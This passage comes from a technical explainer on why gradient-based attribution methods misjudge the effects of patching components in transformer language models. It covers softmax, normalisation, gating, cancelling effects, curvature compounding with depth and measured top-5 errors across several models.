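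The following example uses scores of 4, 4 and 0 with the same values of 1, 1 and 0. The last column uses the derivative of the flattened softmax.

| Change | Finite effect | First-order estimate | Estimate with flattened softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first score to 0 | −0.009 | −0.018 | −0.059 |
| Lower the first two scores to 0 | −0.324 | −0.036 | −0.119 |

Flattening brings the estimate for the joint change closer to the true value, though still far too small, and makes the estimate for the single change worse. Edin and colleagues accept this trade-off and say that the right choice depends on the causal question. A change early in the model might alter both scores or only one, and working out which is difficult because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GIM instead assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores.

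### Normalisation

Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so multiplying the whole vector by a positive number $c$ leaves the result unchanged. Any output $f$ computed from the normalised vector alone satisfies $f(cx)=f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$x\cdot\nabla f(x) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the Input×Gradient contributions from all the entries of $x$. It is zero whatever the output is.

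The function $f = x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ equals 0.6 at the point $(3,4)$, where the length of $x$ is 5. The gradient there is $(0.128, -0.096)$, and multiplying each entry by its input gives $+0.384$ and $-0.384$.

| Entry set to zero | New output | Finite effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | −0.6 | −0.384 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | +0.4 | +0.384 |

The negative contribution of $x_2$ is real, because $x_2$ makes the vector longer and so reduces the output, even though it does not appear in the numerator. The estimate for removing $x_2$ is nearly right, and the estimate for removing $x_1$ has the right sign but is about a third too small. However, the two contributions cannot be read as shares of 0.6.

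Many attribution methods aim for scores that do add up to the output, a property called conservation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show how LayerNorm breaks it. LayerNorm adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so it is not perfectly scale-invariant. Leaving aside its learned scale and shift, they prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\sum_j R(y_j)$$

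where $R$ is the Input×Gradient score of an entry before ($x$) or after ($y$) LayerNorm. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives.

This result holds at a single normalisation step, but the scores of a whole prompt need not sum to zero, because the residual stream also carries each vector around that step. Suppose a layer reads the normalised version of $x=(3,4)$ and adds $(1,-1)$ to the residual stream, giving $(4,3)$. A final normalisation then outputs the first entry divided by the length, which is 0.8. Doubling $x$ would leave the layer's addition unchanged, so the sum would be $(7,7)$, which points in a different direction from $(4,3)$. The Input×Gradient contributions at $x$ sum to $-0.168$, which is neither zero nor the output.

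Normalisation also affects the result of removing a component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads across several model families and sizes and found that later parts of the model partly made up for the loss. One mechanism was a change in the scaling factor of the final LayerNorm. When removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, LayerNorm enlarges the remaining contributions. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

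An ordinary gradient includes this rescaling to first order. Edin and colleagues regard that as a fault, because it lowers the score of a component with a large direct contribution. GIM's second change therefore treats the scaling factor as a constant during the backward pass, which Ali and colleagues had also proposed. In the $(3,4)$ example, a constant scale gives contributions of 0.6 and 0. These sum to the output, but the 0 for $x_2$ does not reflect that removing $x_2$ would raise the output to 1.

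Treating the scale as constant improves the estimate of a finite effect for some replacements and worsens it for others. Kramár and colleagues worked this out for a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the original vector has length 1 and the replacement has the same length but lies at an angle $\theta$ to it, the constant-scale estimate is exact and the ordinary gradient is off by $1-\cos\theta$, which is 0.13 at 30 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. If the replacement points in the same direction but is twice as long, the ordinary gradient is exact and the constant-scale estimate is off by 1.

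A constant scale is therefore better suited to patching a whole residual stream, where the two vectors may have similar lengths but quite different directions. Nanda had recommended it for this. Kramár and colleagues expect it to do more harm than good for a single head or neuron, which changes only a small part of the stream, but they did not test this in a language model.

### Multiplication and gating

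Let $f=u\cdot v$, with $u=3$ and $v=2$. The output is 6 and the gradient is $(2,3)$, so Input×Gradient gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. As with the two tokens that both had to be present, each score is right by itself, but the total is twice the output because both scores count the same 6.

When both factors depend on the same input, double counting makes that input's attribution score wrong. Edin and colleagues give an example with $x=3$, a query $4x=12$ and a key $5x=15$. The attention score is 180, and setting $x$ to zero removes all of it. The gradient of $20x^2$ at $x=3$ is 120, so the first-order estimate of the drop is $120 \times 3 = 360$, twice the true value.

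GIM's third change divides the gradient by 2 at each such multiplication. This makes the estimate exact in the example, but only because the replacement value is zero. If $x$ falls from 3 to 2 instead, the attention score falls from 180 to 80, a loss of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 120, and the halved gradient predicts 60. Halving is also wrong for a component that affects only the query or only the key, because the ordinary gradient doesn't count its contribution twice. Edin and colleagues call the correction an oversimplification for this reason.

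Many recent models also multiply inside their feed-forward layers. A gated layer computes two vectors from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x)\odot(W_u x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$$

The first vector acts as a gate on the second. When an entry of $W_gx$ is large and positive, SiLU returns it almost unchanged, and the entry behaves like the product above. When it is very negative, SiLU returns almost zero and the gate is closed. A closed gate hides effects from the gradient, similar to saturated attention, and can also give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the second factor is 2 and a replacement moves the gate's input from −5 to 3. The product rises by 5.78, but the first-order estimate is −0.42, because SiLU slopes slightly downwards at −5.

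Kramár and colleagues suggest a correction for ordinary feed-forward layers that is similar to their softmax correction. To estimate how one component affects a neuron, they linearise up to the neuron's input and then recompute the activation function. When scoring the neurons themselves, they used each neuron's value after the activation function, which leaves one fewer non-linear step before the output.

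Attention contains two multiplications, one between queries and keys and one between attention weights and values. Ali and colleagues show that, because of these, the attribution scores of a head's inputs sum to those of its outputs plus twice a covariance term, which measures how the attention scores vary with the vectors the head attends to. This term is rarely zero, because the attention scores are computed from those same vectors.

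A simple example is an attention head with two positions, whose values are 1 and 0. The second key is zero, so the second attention score is zero. The first score is the product of a query and a key, $s=qk$, so the head outputs $\sigma(s)$.

| $s$ | Output | Score of value | Score of query | Score of first key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 1.124 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.005 |

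At $s=8$, the scores sum to nearly the full output. But setting the first key to zero would cut the output to 0.5, and that key's score is only 0.003. Scores that sum to the output can therefore still be badly wrong as estimates of the effects of finite changes. Conversely, the two scores for $u\cdot v$ don't sum to the output, although each correctly predicts the effect of removing one factor.

By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying all the inputs by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^n$, the Input×Gradient contributions sum to $n$ times the output. For normalisation $n$ is 0, and for a product of two inputs it is 2. Conservation requires $n=1$, as in a linear layer without a bias. Softmax fits none of these cases, because it returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods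 for Transformer Language Models*, compare this nonzero output to a bias, which no input accounts for.

Ali and colleagues tested two trained transformers for conservation, meaning that the Input×Gradient scores sum to the output. The sums followed the outputs poorly in a model that classified film reviews, and were almost anticorrelated with them in one that classified handwritten digits. Treating attention weights and normalisation scales as constants brought the sums much closer to the outputs, but they still didn't match exactly.

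They then tested the rankings by starting with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restoring the original words from highest score to lowest, and recording the probability of the correct class. A good ranking raises this probability early and so gives a high average. On one set of film reviews, ordinary Input×Gradient averaged 0.847. Holding attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding the normalisation scale constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. Normalisation seems to have been a larger problem than attention on these reviews.

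Edin and colleagues ran a comparable test by removing each of GIM's three changes in turn. They replaced tokens with a whitespace embedding, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the average fall in the output as a share of its original value. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the average fall was 0.59 with the full method, 0.53 without the flattened softmax, 0.37 without the constant scale and 0.09 without the halving. Across five models and six datasets, removing the flattened softmax never reduced the average fall by more than 0.13 and sometimes increased it. Correcting for self-repair mattered much less than correcting for multiplication, even though self-repair may be common.

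Both tests change many tokens together, so they favour scores that reflect joint effects. They show that the altered gradients rank tokens better for joint changes, but not that these gradients predict the effect of replacing one token. Arras and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Methods that divide up the logit must treat parts of the model as linear. Plain gradients need no such simplification, but they explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself.

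### Effects that cancel

Large relative errors can also occur when every operation is only slightly curved. A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through the later layers that read it, and these two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose that replacing the component changes the output by $+10$ directly and by $-9$ indirectly, for a total of $+1$. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10-9.9=0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

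Cancellation can also cause a linear approximation to give an irrelevant component a substantial score. If a component's true direct effect is $+10$ and its true indirect effect is $-10$, it makes no difference overall, but underestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives it a score of $+1$. Kramár and colleagues studied only missed components, so they did not measure how often this happens.

Parts of a single vector can have large opposing effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports an experiment on film reviews in which a direction in the last residual stream vector of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, was trained to move the answer towards the one expected for another review. Copying only this direction from the other review moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire vector. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest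 of the vector must have moved the answer back by about twice the effect of copying the whole vector.

AtP\* includes a procedure called GradDrop to find components that cancellation hides. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. An indirect effect that passes through the dropped layer no longer cancels the direct effect. For a model with $L$ layers, GradDrop adds up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L-1$ rather than $L$, because dropping the component's own layer also removes its direct effect.

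Suppose the component above belongs to a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes through a single later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.1. The combined score is $(10+0+10\times0.1)/11=1$. This matches the true effect only by luck, since a deeper model would give a lower score, but it is high enough for a researcher to notice the component. GradDrop would also give a score of about 0.9 to a component whose effects of $+10$ and $-10$ cancelled exactly, so researchers need to check its scores with activation patching.

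In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons on the Barcelona prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of three of these neurons. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total for one and 12.2 times for another, while the median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. These two high ratios fit the explanation that an indirect effect was cancelling most of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

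GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes, or about half that computation if intermediate results are reused. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for studying a single pair of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so a component missed in one pair often shows up in others. Averaging over many pairs therefore leaves fewer missed components for GradDrop to recover.

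## How curvature combines from layer to layer

A change made early in a network passes through many curved operations before it reaches the output. Their curvatures can add up, multiply or cancel. The combined effect depends largely on whether each layer stretches or shrinks the change.

### Two functions in a row

Let $h(x)=f(g(x))$, where $g$ and $f$ each take one number and return one number. The slope of $h$ is $f'(g(x))\,g'(x)$. Differentiating again gives

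$$h''(x) = f''(g(x))\,g'(x)^2 + f'(g(x))\,g''(x)$$

The first term comes from the curvature of $f$. If $g$ doubles a small step before it reaches $f$, this term becomes four times as large, because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the step. The second term is the curvature of $g$ multiplied by the slope of $f$.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a matching bound for functions of vectors. It uses two constants for each function. The Lipschitz constant $L(f)$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. The curvature constant $L(Df)$ is the fastest rate at which the Jacobian $Df$, the matrix of first derivatives, can change as the input moves. With ordinary Euclidean distances, the bound is

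$$L(Dh) \le L(Df)\,L(g)^2 + L(f)\,L(Dg)$$

The proof compares the Jacobian of $h$ at two inputs $x$ and $y$ by splitting the difference in two:

$$Df(g(x))\,[Dg(x)-Dg(y)] + [Df(g(x))-Df(g(y))]\,Dg(y)$$

The first bracket is at most $L(Dg)\lVert x-y\rVert$ in size, and the Jacobian of $f$ can multiply it by up to $L(f)$. For the second bracket, $g(x)$ and $g(y)$ are at most $L(g)\lVert x-y\rVert$ apart, so the Jacobian of $f$ changes by at most $L(Df)\,L(g)\lVert x-y\rVert$. Multiplying by $Dg(y)$ adds another factor of up to $L(g)$, which is why $L(g)$ appears squared.

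When $h$ returns a single number, the remainder for a step $\delta$ is at most $\tfrac12 L(Dh)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. A bound on curvature therefore also bounds the error of the first-order estimate, but this bound can be far above the actual error. For example, let $g(x)=e^x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and let $f(y)=\ln y$. Then $L(g)$ and $L(Dg)$ are both 2.72, and $L(f)$ and $L(Df)$ are both 1, so the bound on the curvature of $f(g(x))$ is $2.72^2+2.72=10.1$, even though $f(g(x))=x$ has no curvature.

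### A stack of identical layers

Entesari and colleagues apply their theorem one layer at a time. Suppose every layer has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ and curvature constant $c$, and let $C_k$ be the curvature bound for the first $k$ layers. Starting from $C_0=0$,

$$C_{k+1} = c\,\lambda^{2k} + \lambda\,C_k$$

The new layer adds its own curvature, scaled by the square of the stretching that came before it, and multiplies the existing curvature by $\lambda$. After $K$ layers,

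$$C_K = c\,\lambda^{K-1}\,(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{K-1})$$

The table uses $c=0.1$. The slope bound is $\lambda^K$, the most that the whole stack can stretch a small change.

| $\lambda$ | Curvature bound, 12 layers | Curvature bound, 32 layers | Slope bound, 12 layers | Slope bound, 32 layers | Curvature ÷ slope, 12 layers | Curvature ÷ slope, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.037 | 0.282 | 0.034 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
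| 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 386 | 3.1 | 21 | 1.9 | 18 |

When $\lambda=1$, the curvatures add up, and the bound grows in proportion to depth. If each layer can stretch differences by 10%, the bound reaches 386 at 32 layers. If each layer instead shrinks differences by 10%, the bound peaks at 0.28 after seven layers and then falls.

As a stack of shrinking layers gets deeper, its slope shrinks along with the error bound, so the first-order estimate and its error get smaller together. The falling bound therefore doesn't mean that first-order estimates work better for deeper stacks. Relative error matters more than absolute error because people mostly compare attribution scores with one another.

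Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure relative curvature by dividing the size of the Hessian by the gradient norm. For small steps, the error as a fraction of the gradient norm is at most about half this ratio times the square of the step length. For a chain of functions of one number, $f_1$ to $f_K$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{h''}{h'} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{f_i''}{f_i'} \prod_{j<i} f_j'$$

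The slopes of the layers after $i$ cancel, because those layers scale the estimate and the error by the same amount. The slopes before $i$ remain, because they determine how large the change is when it reaches layer $i$. (Srinivas and colleagues print the product as including layer $i$'s own slope, but the chain rule stops it one layer earlier.)

The last two columns of the table give this ratio for layers whose slopes all equal $\lambda$. It rises with depth in every row. For $\lambda=0.9$ it levels off at 1.11, because a change is so small by the time it reaches the later layers that their curvature hardly affects it. In this simple model, relative error grows with depth even when absolute error falls, but relative error grows without limit only if the layers do not shrink the change.

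Second-order corrections also become less reliable with depth. The error left after such a correction depends on how fast the Hessian itself changes, and Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, derive a composition rule for that rate. For functions of one number, it follows from

$$h''' = f'''\,(g')^3 + 3f''\,g'\,g'' + f'\,g'''$$

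The middle term multiplies a layer's curvature by the curvature built up in earlier layers. With $\lambda=1$, $c=0.1$ and third derivatives of at most 0.1 in each layer, the bound on $h'''$ grows almost sixfold between 12 and 32 layers, from 3.2 to 18, while the curvature bound grows less than threefold.

### Residual connections

A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the next vector is $x_{k+1}=x_k+B_k(x_k)$. Copying $x_k$ is linear, so all the curvature comes from $B_k$. The copy also carries any change in $x_k$ forward at full size. The simplest bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore $1+L(B_k)$, where $L(B_k)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $B_k$. This bound is above 1 unless $B_k$ is constant.

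Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, give the corresponding bound for the Jacobian $J$ of a whole residual transformer:

$$\lVert J\rVert \le \prod_k \lVert I+\partial B_k\rVert \le \exp\Big(\sum_k \lVert\partial B_k\rVert\Big)$$

If every $\partial B_k$ has size 0.1, the exponential is 3.3 at 12 layers and 24.5 at 32. Ramasinghe and colleagues caution that such an upper bound does not show that curvature must rise with depth, because residual connections and normalisation may keep the actual curvature below the bound.

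They also measured curvature while training large transformers and found that it did increase with depth. However, they measured the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights, rescaled to account for the optimiser's step sizes. The remainder in attribution depends on curvature with respect to activations, with the weights fixed. The two can differ completely; for example, $f=w^2x$ is curved in the weight $w$ but linear in the input $x$. Their result is therefore only weak evidence about attribution errors.

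Some of the growth in these bounds comes from the calculation method. For example, a residual layer $x-0.2\,\phi(x)$, where the slope of $\phi$ is always between 0 and 1, has a slope between 0.8 and 1, so it never amplifies a change in its input. But adding the bounds for its two terms, 1 and 0.2, gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.2, which compounds to about 342 over 32 layers.

Entesari and colleagues use a tighter method that moves the average slope of $\phi$ into the linear part. In this example, the layer becomes $0.9x-0.2\,(\phi(x)-x/2)$. The linear part has size 0.9 and the rest can add at most 0.1, which gives the correct constant of 1. After 32 layers, the two methods give results that differ by a factor of 342 for the same network.

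Using one constant for all inputs loosens the bound further. A first-order estimate starts from a particular activation, so the constant only needs to cover steps from that point. Entesari and colleagues call this an anchored Lipschitz constant. For the function $\tanh$, the ordinary constant is 1, but the constant anchored at $x=2$ is below 0.582. They found that anchoring significantly improved the bounds for networks of various depths trained to recognise handwritten digits.

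### An exact sum over layers

For a fully connected network, the Hessian at a given input can be written exactly. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive it as a sum with one term for each hidden layer:

$$H = \sum_I B_I^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_I\odot\sigma''(z_I)\big)\,B_I$$

Here $z_I$ is the vector of inputs to the neurons in layer $I$, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of their activation function. The matrix $B_I$ is the Jacobian of $z_I$ with respect to the network's input, and $F_I$ holds the derivatives of the chosen output with respect to the neurons' outputs. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

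For a particular step $\delta$, the formula becomes a sum over individual neurons:

$$\delta^\top H\,\delta = \sum_n F_n\,\sigma''(z_n)\,m_n^2$$

where $m_n$ is the distance that the step moves the input of neuron $n$, to first order. A neuron contributes a lot if the step moves it far, its activation function is strongly curved there, and the output depends on it. If any of these factors is zero, the neuron contributes nothing.

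Suppose the step moves one early neuron by 0.5, the neuron's second derivative is 0.4, and the output's derivative with respect to it is 2. The neuron then contributes $2\times0.4\times0.5^2=0.2$ to the quadratic form. A later neuron moves by 1.5 and has a second derivative of −0.4 and an output derivative of 0.5, so it contributes $0.5\times(-0.4)\times1.5^2=-0.45$. If these are the only curved neurons, the quadratic form is −0.25 and the quadratic part of the remainder is half that, −0.125. A bound that ignores signs would use $0.2+0.45=0.65$ instead of −0.25.

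The same calculation applies to an internal component if we treat its activation as the input and count only the layers after it. An early component has more terms in its sum than a late one, so errors can accumulate with depth, but the total isn't always larger because terms with opposite signs cancel. For example, if each layer has a slope of 1 and a curvature of +0.1 or −0.1, chosen at random, the total curvature typically has a magnitude of about 0.35 for 12 layers and 0.57 for 32. If all the curvatures had the same sign, the magnitudes would be 1.2 and 3.2.

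The formula also shows why a component's own activation function tells you little about the error from patching that component. The component may be almost linear while the neurons that receive its output are strongly curved.

Singla and Feizi used a curvature bound to find the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer. They could prove that they had found the smallest change in 44% of cases for a digit classifier with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four. The method depends on tight curvature bounds, so this decline could reflect looser bounds or more strongly curved networks. They also note that the bounds can be large for networks trained without a penalty on curvature, especially deep ones.

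Srinivas and colleagues trained image classifiers to have low curvature and report much lower values than in standard models with similar accuracy, so a deep network doesn't need high curvature to perform well, at least on these image tasks. Their theoretical bound is much looser than the one-dimensional formula above because, for vectors, it multiplies each layer's term by the number of entries in the layer's output. That factor would be 768 for a layer as wide as GPT-2 Small's residual stream. When they turned the bound into a training penalty, they replaced the product of the normalisation layers' Lipschitz constants with a sum of logarithms because the product grew exponentially.

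### Why no depth-wide theorem covers a transformer

Zhang and Wang's error bound applies to one component, one input and one replacement. In an appendix, they explain why they do not extend it to a whole transformer. Stretching by successive layers can make the constants grow multiplicatively, and composing the layers also introduces mixed second derivatives, like those in the cross-token terms described earlier.

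For example, changing one early vector can alter both the query at one later position and the key at another. Adding up the curvature along each path separately would leave out the interaction between these two changes.

Zhang and Wang describe a rough approximation that ignores the mixed derivatives, evaluates every later Hessian at the original activations, and adds up the layers' quadratic terms. They use it only as intuition for trends with depth and say it is not a proved bound.

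Attention also makes it hard to find useful constants. Queries and keys are both linear in a head's input, so attention scores can grow with the square of that input, and the head's slope has no upper limit if the input can be arbitrarily large. Normalising the input first limits its size but adds curvature. Dividing a vector $x$ by its length has a slope of at most $1/\lVert x\rVert$ and a curvature proportional to $1/\lVert x\rVert^2$, and both become very large near zero. Doubling the length of the residual stream cuts this curvature to a quarter, so layers with the same weights can have quite different curvature at different depths.

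The theorems about whole networks do not address these problems. Srinivas et al. leave out self-attention, while Singla and Feizi (and, separately, Entesari et al.) work with layers that apply an activation function to each entry separately. The two-function theorem covers attention on a limited range of inputs, but using it would still require finding the constants.

Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the Hessian changes when attention heads at different depths are patched. In GPT-2, the median estimate was 0.065 in the first layer, between 0.001 and 0.002 in the middle layers, and 0.0001 in the last. They attribute the decline to later heads having fewer layers after them, as compounding would suggest. But most of the absolute decline comes right after the first layer, which looks more like something peculiar to that layer than a steady build-up across layers.

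In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers to GPT-2's 12, the medians showed no strong trend and stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, though individual heads occasionally had much higher values. Zhang and Wang suggest that Gemma's architecture spreads its non-linearity more evenly across layers. The estimates also depend on the scale of the activations. If a head's output is larger in one layer than in another, the same proportional change is a longer step, so the Hessian changes less per unit of distance. These figures therefore do not show whether errors accumulate.

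### Shattered gradients

Another way to study non-linearity is to compare the gradients at two inputs. If they are nearly the same, the gradient at one input is a good guide to the slope at the other. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that this similarity can disappear quickly as networks get deeper.

The simplest networks that Balduzzi and colleagues tested took in one number and returned one number, and had random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. The researchers computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The researchers call such gradients "shattered".

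The Hessian does not measure this, because a ReLU network is locally linear except where a ReLU switches on or off. In a deep network with random weights, there can be many such points between two nearby inputs.

Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated how the correlation between gradients at two inputs depends on $L$, the number of layers between a neuron and the output. They assumed that half the neurons in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as expected if the two inputs activate neurons independently. The standard scaling of random weights then keeps the gradient's variance constant from layer to layer, but the covariance halves at each layer because only half of the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other.

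In a residual network, the skip connection adds an unchanged copy of the gradient at every layer. Without normalisation, each layer doubles the variance and multiplies the covariance by 1.5, so the correlation falls by a quarter. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using its mean and variance over a batch of inputs, slows the decline much further.

| Untrained ReLU network | Correlation between gradients | 12 layers | 32 layers |
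|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | 0.0002 | 0.0000000002 |
| Residual, without normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Residual, with batch normalisation | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Scaling down what each layer adds to the residual stream also helps. For a residual network with 100 layers and batch normalisation, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 without this scaling and 0.7 when each layer's contribution is one-tenth as large.

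These results show that a network's design matters at least as much as its depth. Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a way of choosing the initial weights, called "looks linear", that prevents shattering without skip connections. In preliminary experiments, they used it to train plain networks with about 200 layers.

Transformers also have residual connections, so their gradients should change less between inputs than those of plain networks of the same depth. But the numbers in the table don't apply to transformers. They describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Their proofs also cover only fully connected networks without attention, although they report similar shattering in convolutional networks on real data.

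The assumption about which neurons are on may also fail in a transformer. Batch normalisation turns most neurons on for about half of all inputs. LayerNorm rescales the entries of a single vector, so a neuron can still be on for every input. In plain networks without batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues found that neurons in the fiftieth layer were either always on or always off. A neuron that is always on is effectively linear, so a very deep network can use little of its non-linearity.

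Shattering would be a serious problem for token replacement, because the gradient at the original token would give almost no information about the slope near the new one. It is also one reason to average gradients over many slightly altered inputs, as SmoothGrad does. But rapid changes in slope do not always cause large errors in the output. If the slope fluctuates around a steady average, the finite effect follows that average, and the error comes from sampling the slope at a single point.

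### Linear fits across many tokens

A layer can look almost linear across many tokens even if its gradient is a poor guide for any one of them. One tests for this kind of linearity by collecting residual stream vectors before and after the layer and finding the single matrix that best maps the first set to the second.

A residual connection makes a good linear fit likely, because most of the output is a copy of the input. If the layer adds a vector one-tenth as long as its input, predicting no change leaves only 1% of the squared length unexplained, whether or not the added vector is a linear function of the input.

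Take a layer that turns a number $x$ into

$$y = x + 0.05\sin(40x)$$

Consider the function $y = x + 0.05\sin(40x)$. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a straight line with slope 1 explains 99.6% of the variance in $y$, but the function's own slope, $1+2\cos(40x)$, swings between −1 and 3. At $x=0$ the slope is 3, so the first-order estimate of the change in $y$ for a step of 0.1 is 0.3. The true change is 0.062, about one-fifth of the estimate.

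First-order estimates can also be accurate when a single straight line fits the function poorly. The function $y=|x|$ is linear on each side of zero, so first-order estimates are exact for any step that does not cross zero. But over the same evenly spread inputs, the best straight line is flat and explains none of the variance.

A linear fit also gives most weight to the directions in which tokens vary most. The activations on two matched prompts, such as those that swap John and Mary, may differ only in a direction that accounts for little of this variation. The fit could then be excellent overall while missing the change that activation patching measures. Later layers can also amplify a small error at one layer. A better test of local linearity is to start from one token's vector, move it towards the replacement and compare the actual change with the gradient's prediction.

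### Stable regions around activations

Experiments that move activations away from their usual values suggest that the output's sensitivity has more structure than white noise. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes regions of the residual stream within which small changes barely affect the output, while at the boundaries between them the output is highly sensitive. The regions form during training and become more sharply defined as training continues or models get larger.

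Janiak and colleagues report that similar prompts tend to fall in the same region and that activations from the same region lead to similar next-token predictions. These regions also appear to be much larger than the polytopes (linear regions of a ReLU network) that earlier researchers studied. An activation could therefore move across many polytopes, each with a slightly different gradient, while the output barely changes.

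The layers after such an activation must together shrink small changes within a region and stretch changes near a boundary. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole space must be at least as large as the steepest slope near the boundaries, so it greatly overstates the slope elsewhere. This is another reason to expect composition bounds such as 386 to be far above the error for a typical small step.

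A replacement that stays within a region has little effect, and a small gradient correctly predicts this. If the replacement crosses into another region, the effect can be large even though the gradient at the start is small. A saturated attention weight causes the same problem, but here all the later layers together can cause it even if no single attention head is saturated.

Flat regions could also affect how tokens rank against one another. When every token's gradient is small, the ranking depends on the slight slopes that remain inside the region, and the tokens with the largest slopes may not be the ones whose replacement would move the activation across a boundary. This is only a possible consequence, because Janiak and colleagues describe sensitivity rather than attribution scores.

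If larger models do have sharper boundaries, their gradients may be less useful for predicting the output on the other side. Suppose, as a simple model, that the output is $\sigma(k(x-1))$, which has a boundary at $x=1$ that becomes sharper as $k$ increases. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output by 0.96 when $k=4$ and by almost exactly 1 when $k=10$, but the first-order estimate of that change, using the gradient at $x=0$, falls from 0.14 to 0.0009.

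## Measured errors in language models and second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang measured the errors in trained language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, since bounds and toy models cannot be used to determine how large those errors are. They patched components one at a time and compared each measured effect with its first-order estimate. They also tested a correction that adds the quadratic term to the estimate.

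### Tasks and error measure

The experiments used three tasks. The name task, or indirect object identification (IOI), uses prompts like the earlier one about John and Mary, and the second prompt swaps the names. In Greater-Than, the prompt gives the year a war began, and the model should complete the end year so that it is later. In factual completion, the model supplies a fact. For Greater-Than and factual completion, the second prompt replaces one early token with a random one from the vocabulary. The output $f$ is the log-probability of the correct next token.

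The main measure is the top-5 relative error. Let $T$ be the five components with the largest measured effects. The error is

$$\frac{\tfrac15\sum_{i\in T}|\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i|}{\max_i\Delta_i-\min_i\Delta_i}$$

If the measured effects range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the estimates for the top five components are off by 0.4 on average, the error is 20%. The top five are chosen by measured effect, so the error shows how badly a method misjudges important components. An unimportant head with a high estimate doesn't change it.

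The table gives the top-5 error for attention heads, in per cent. The one-step and five-step columns are second-order corrections, and path integration averages the gradient at ten points along the replacement.

| Task | Model | Layers | First-order | One-step | Five-step | Path integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 24 | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
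| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 24 | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | not run |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 24 | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
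| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
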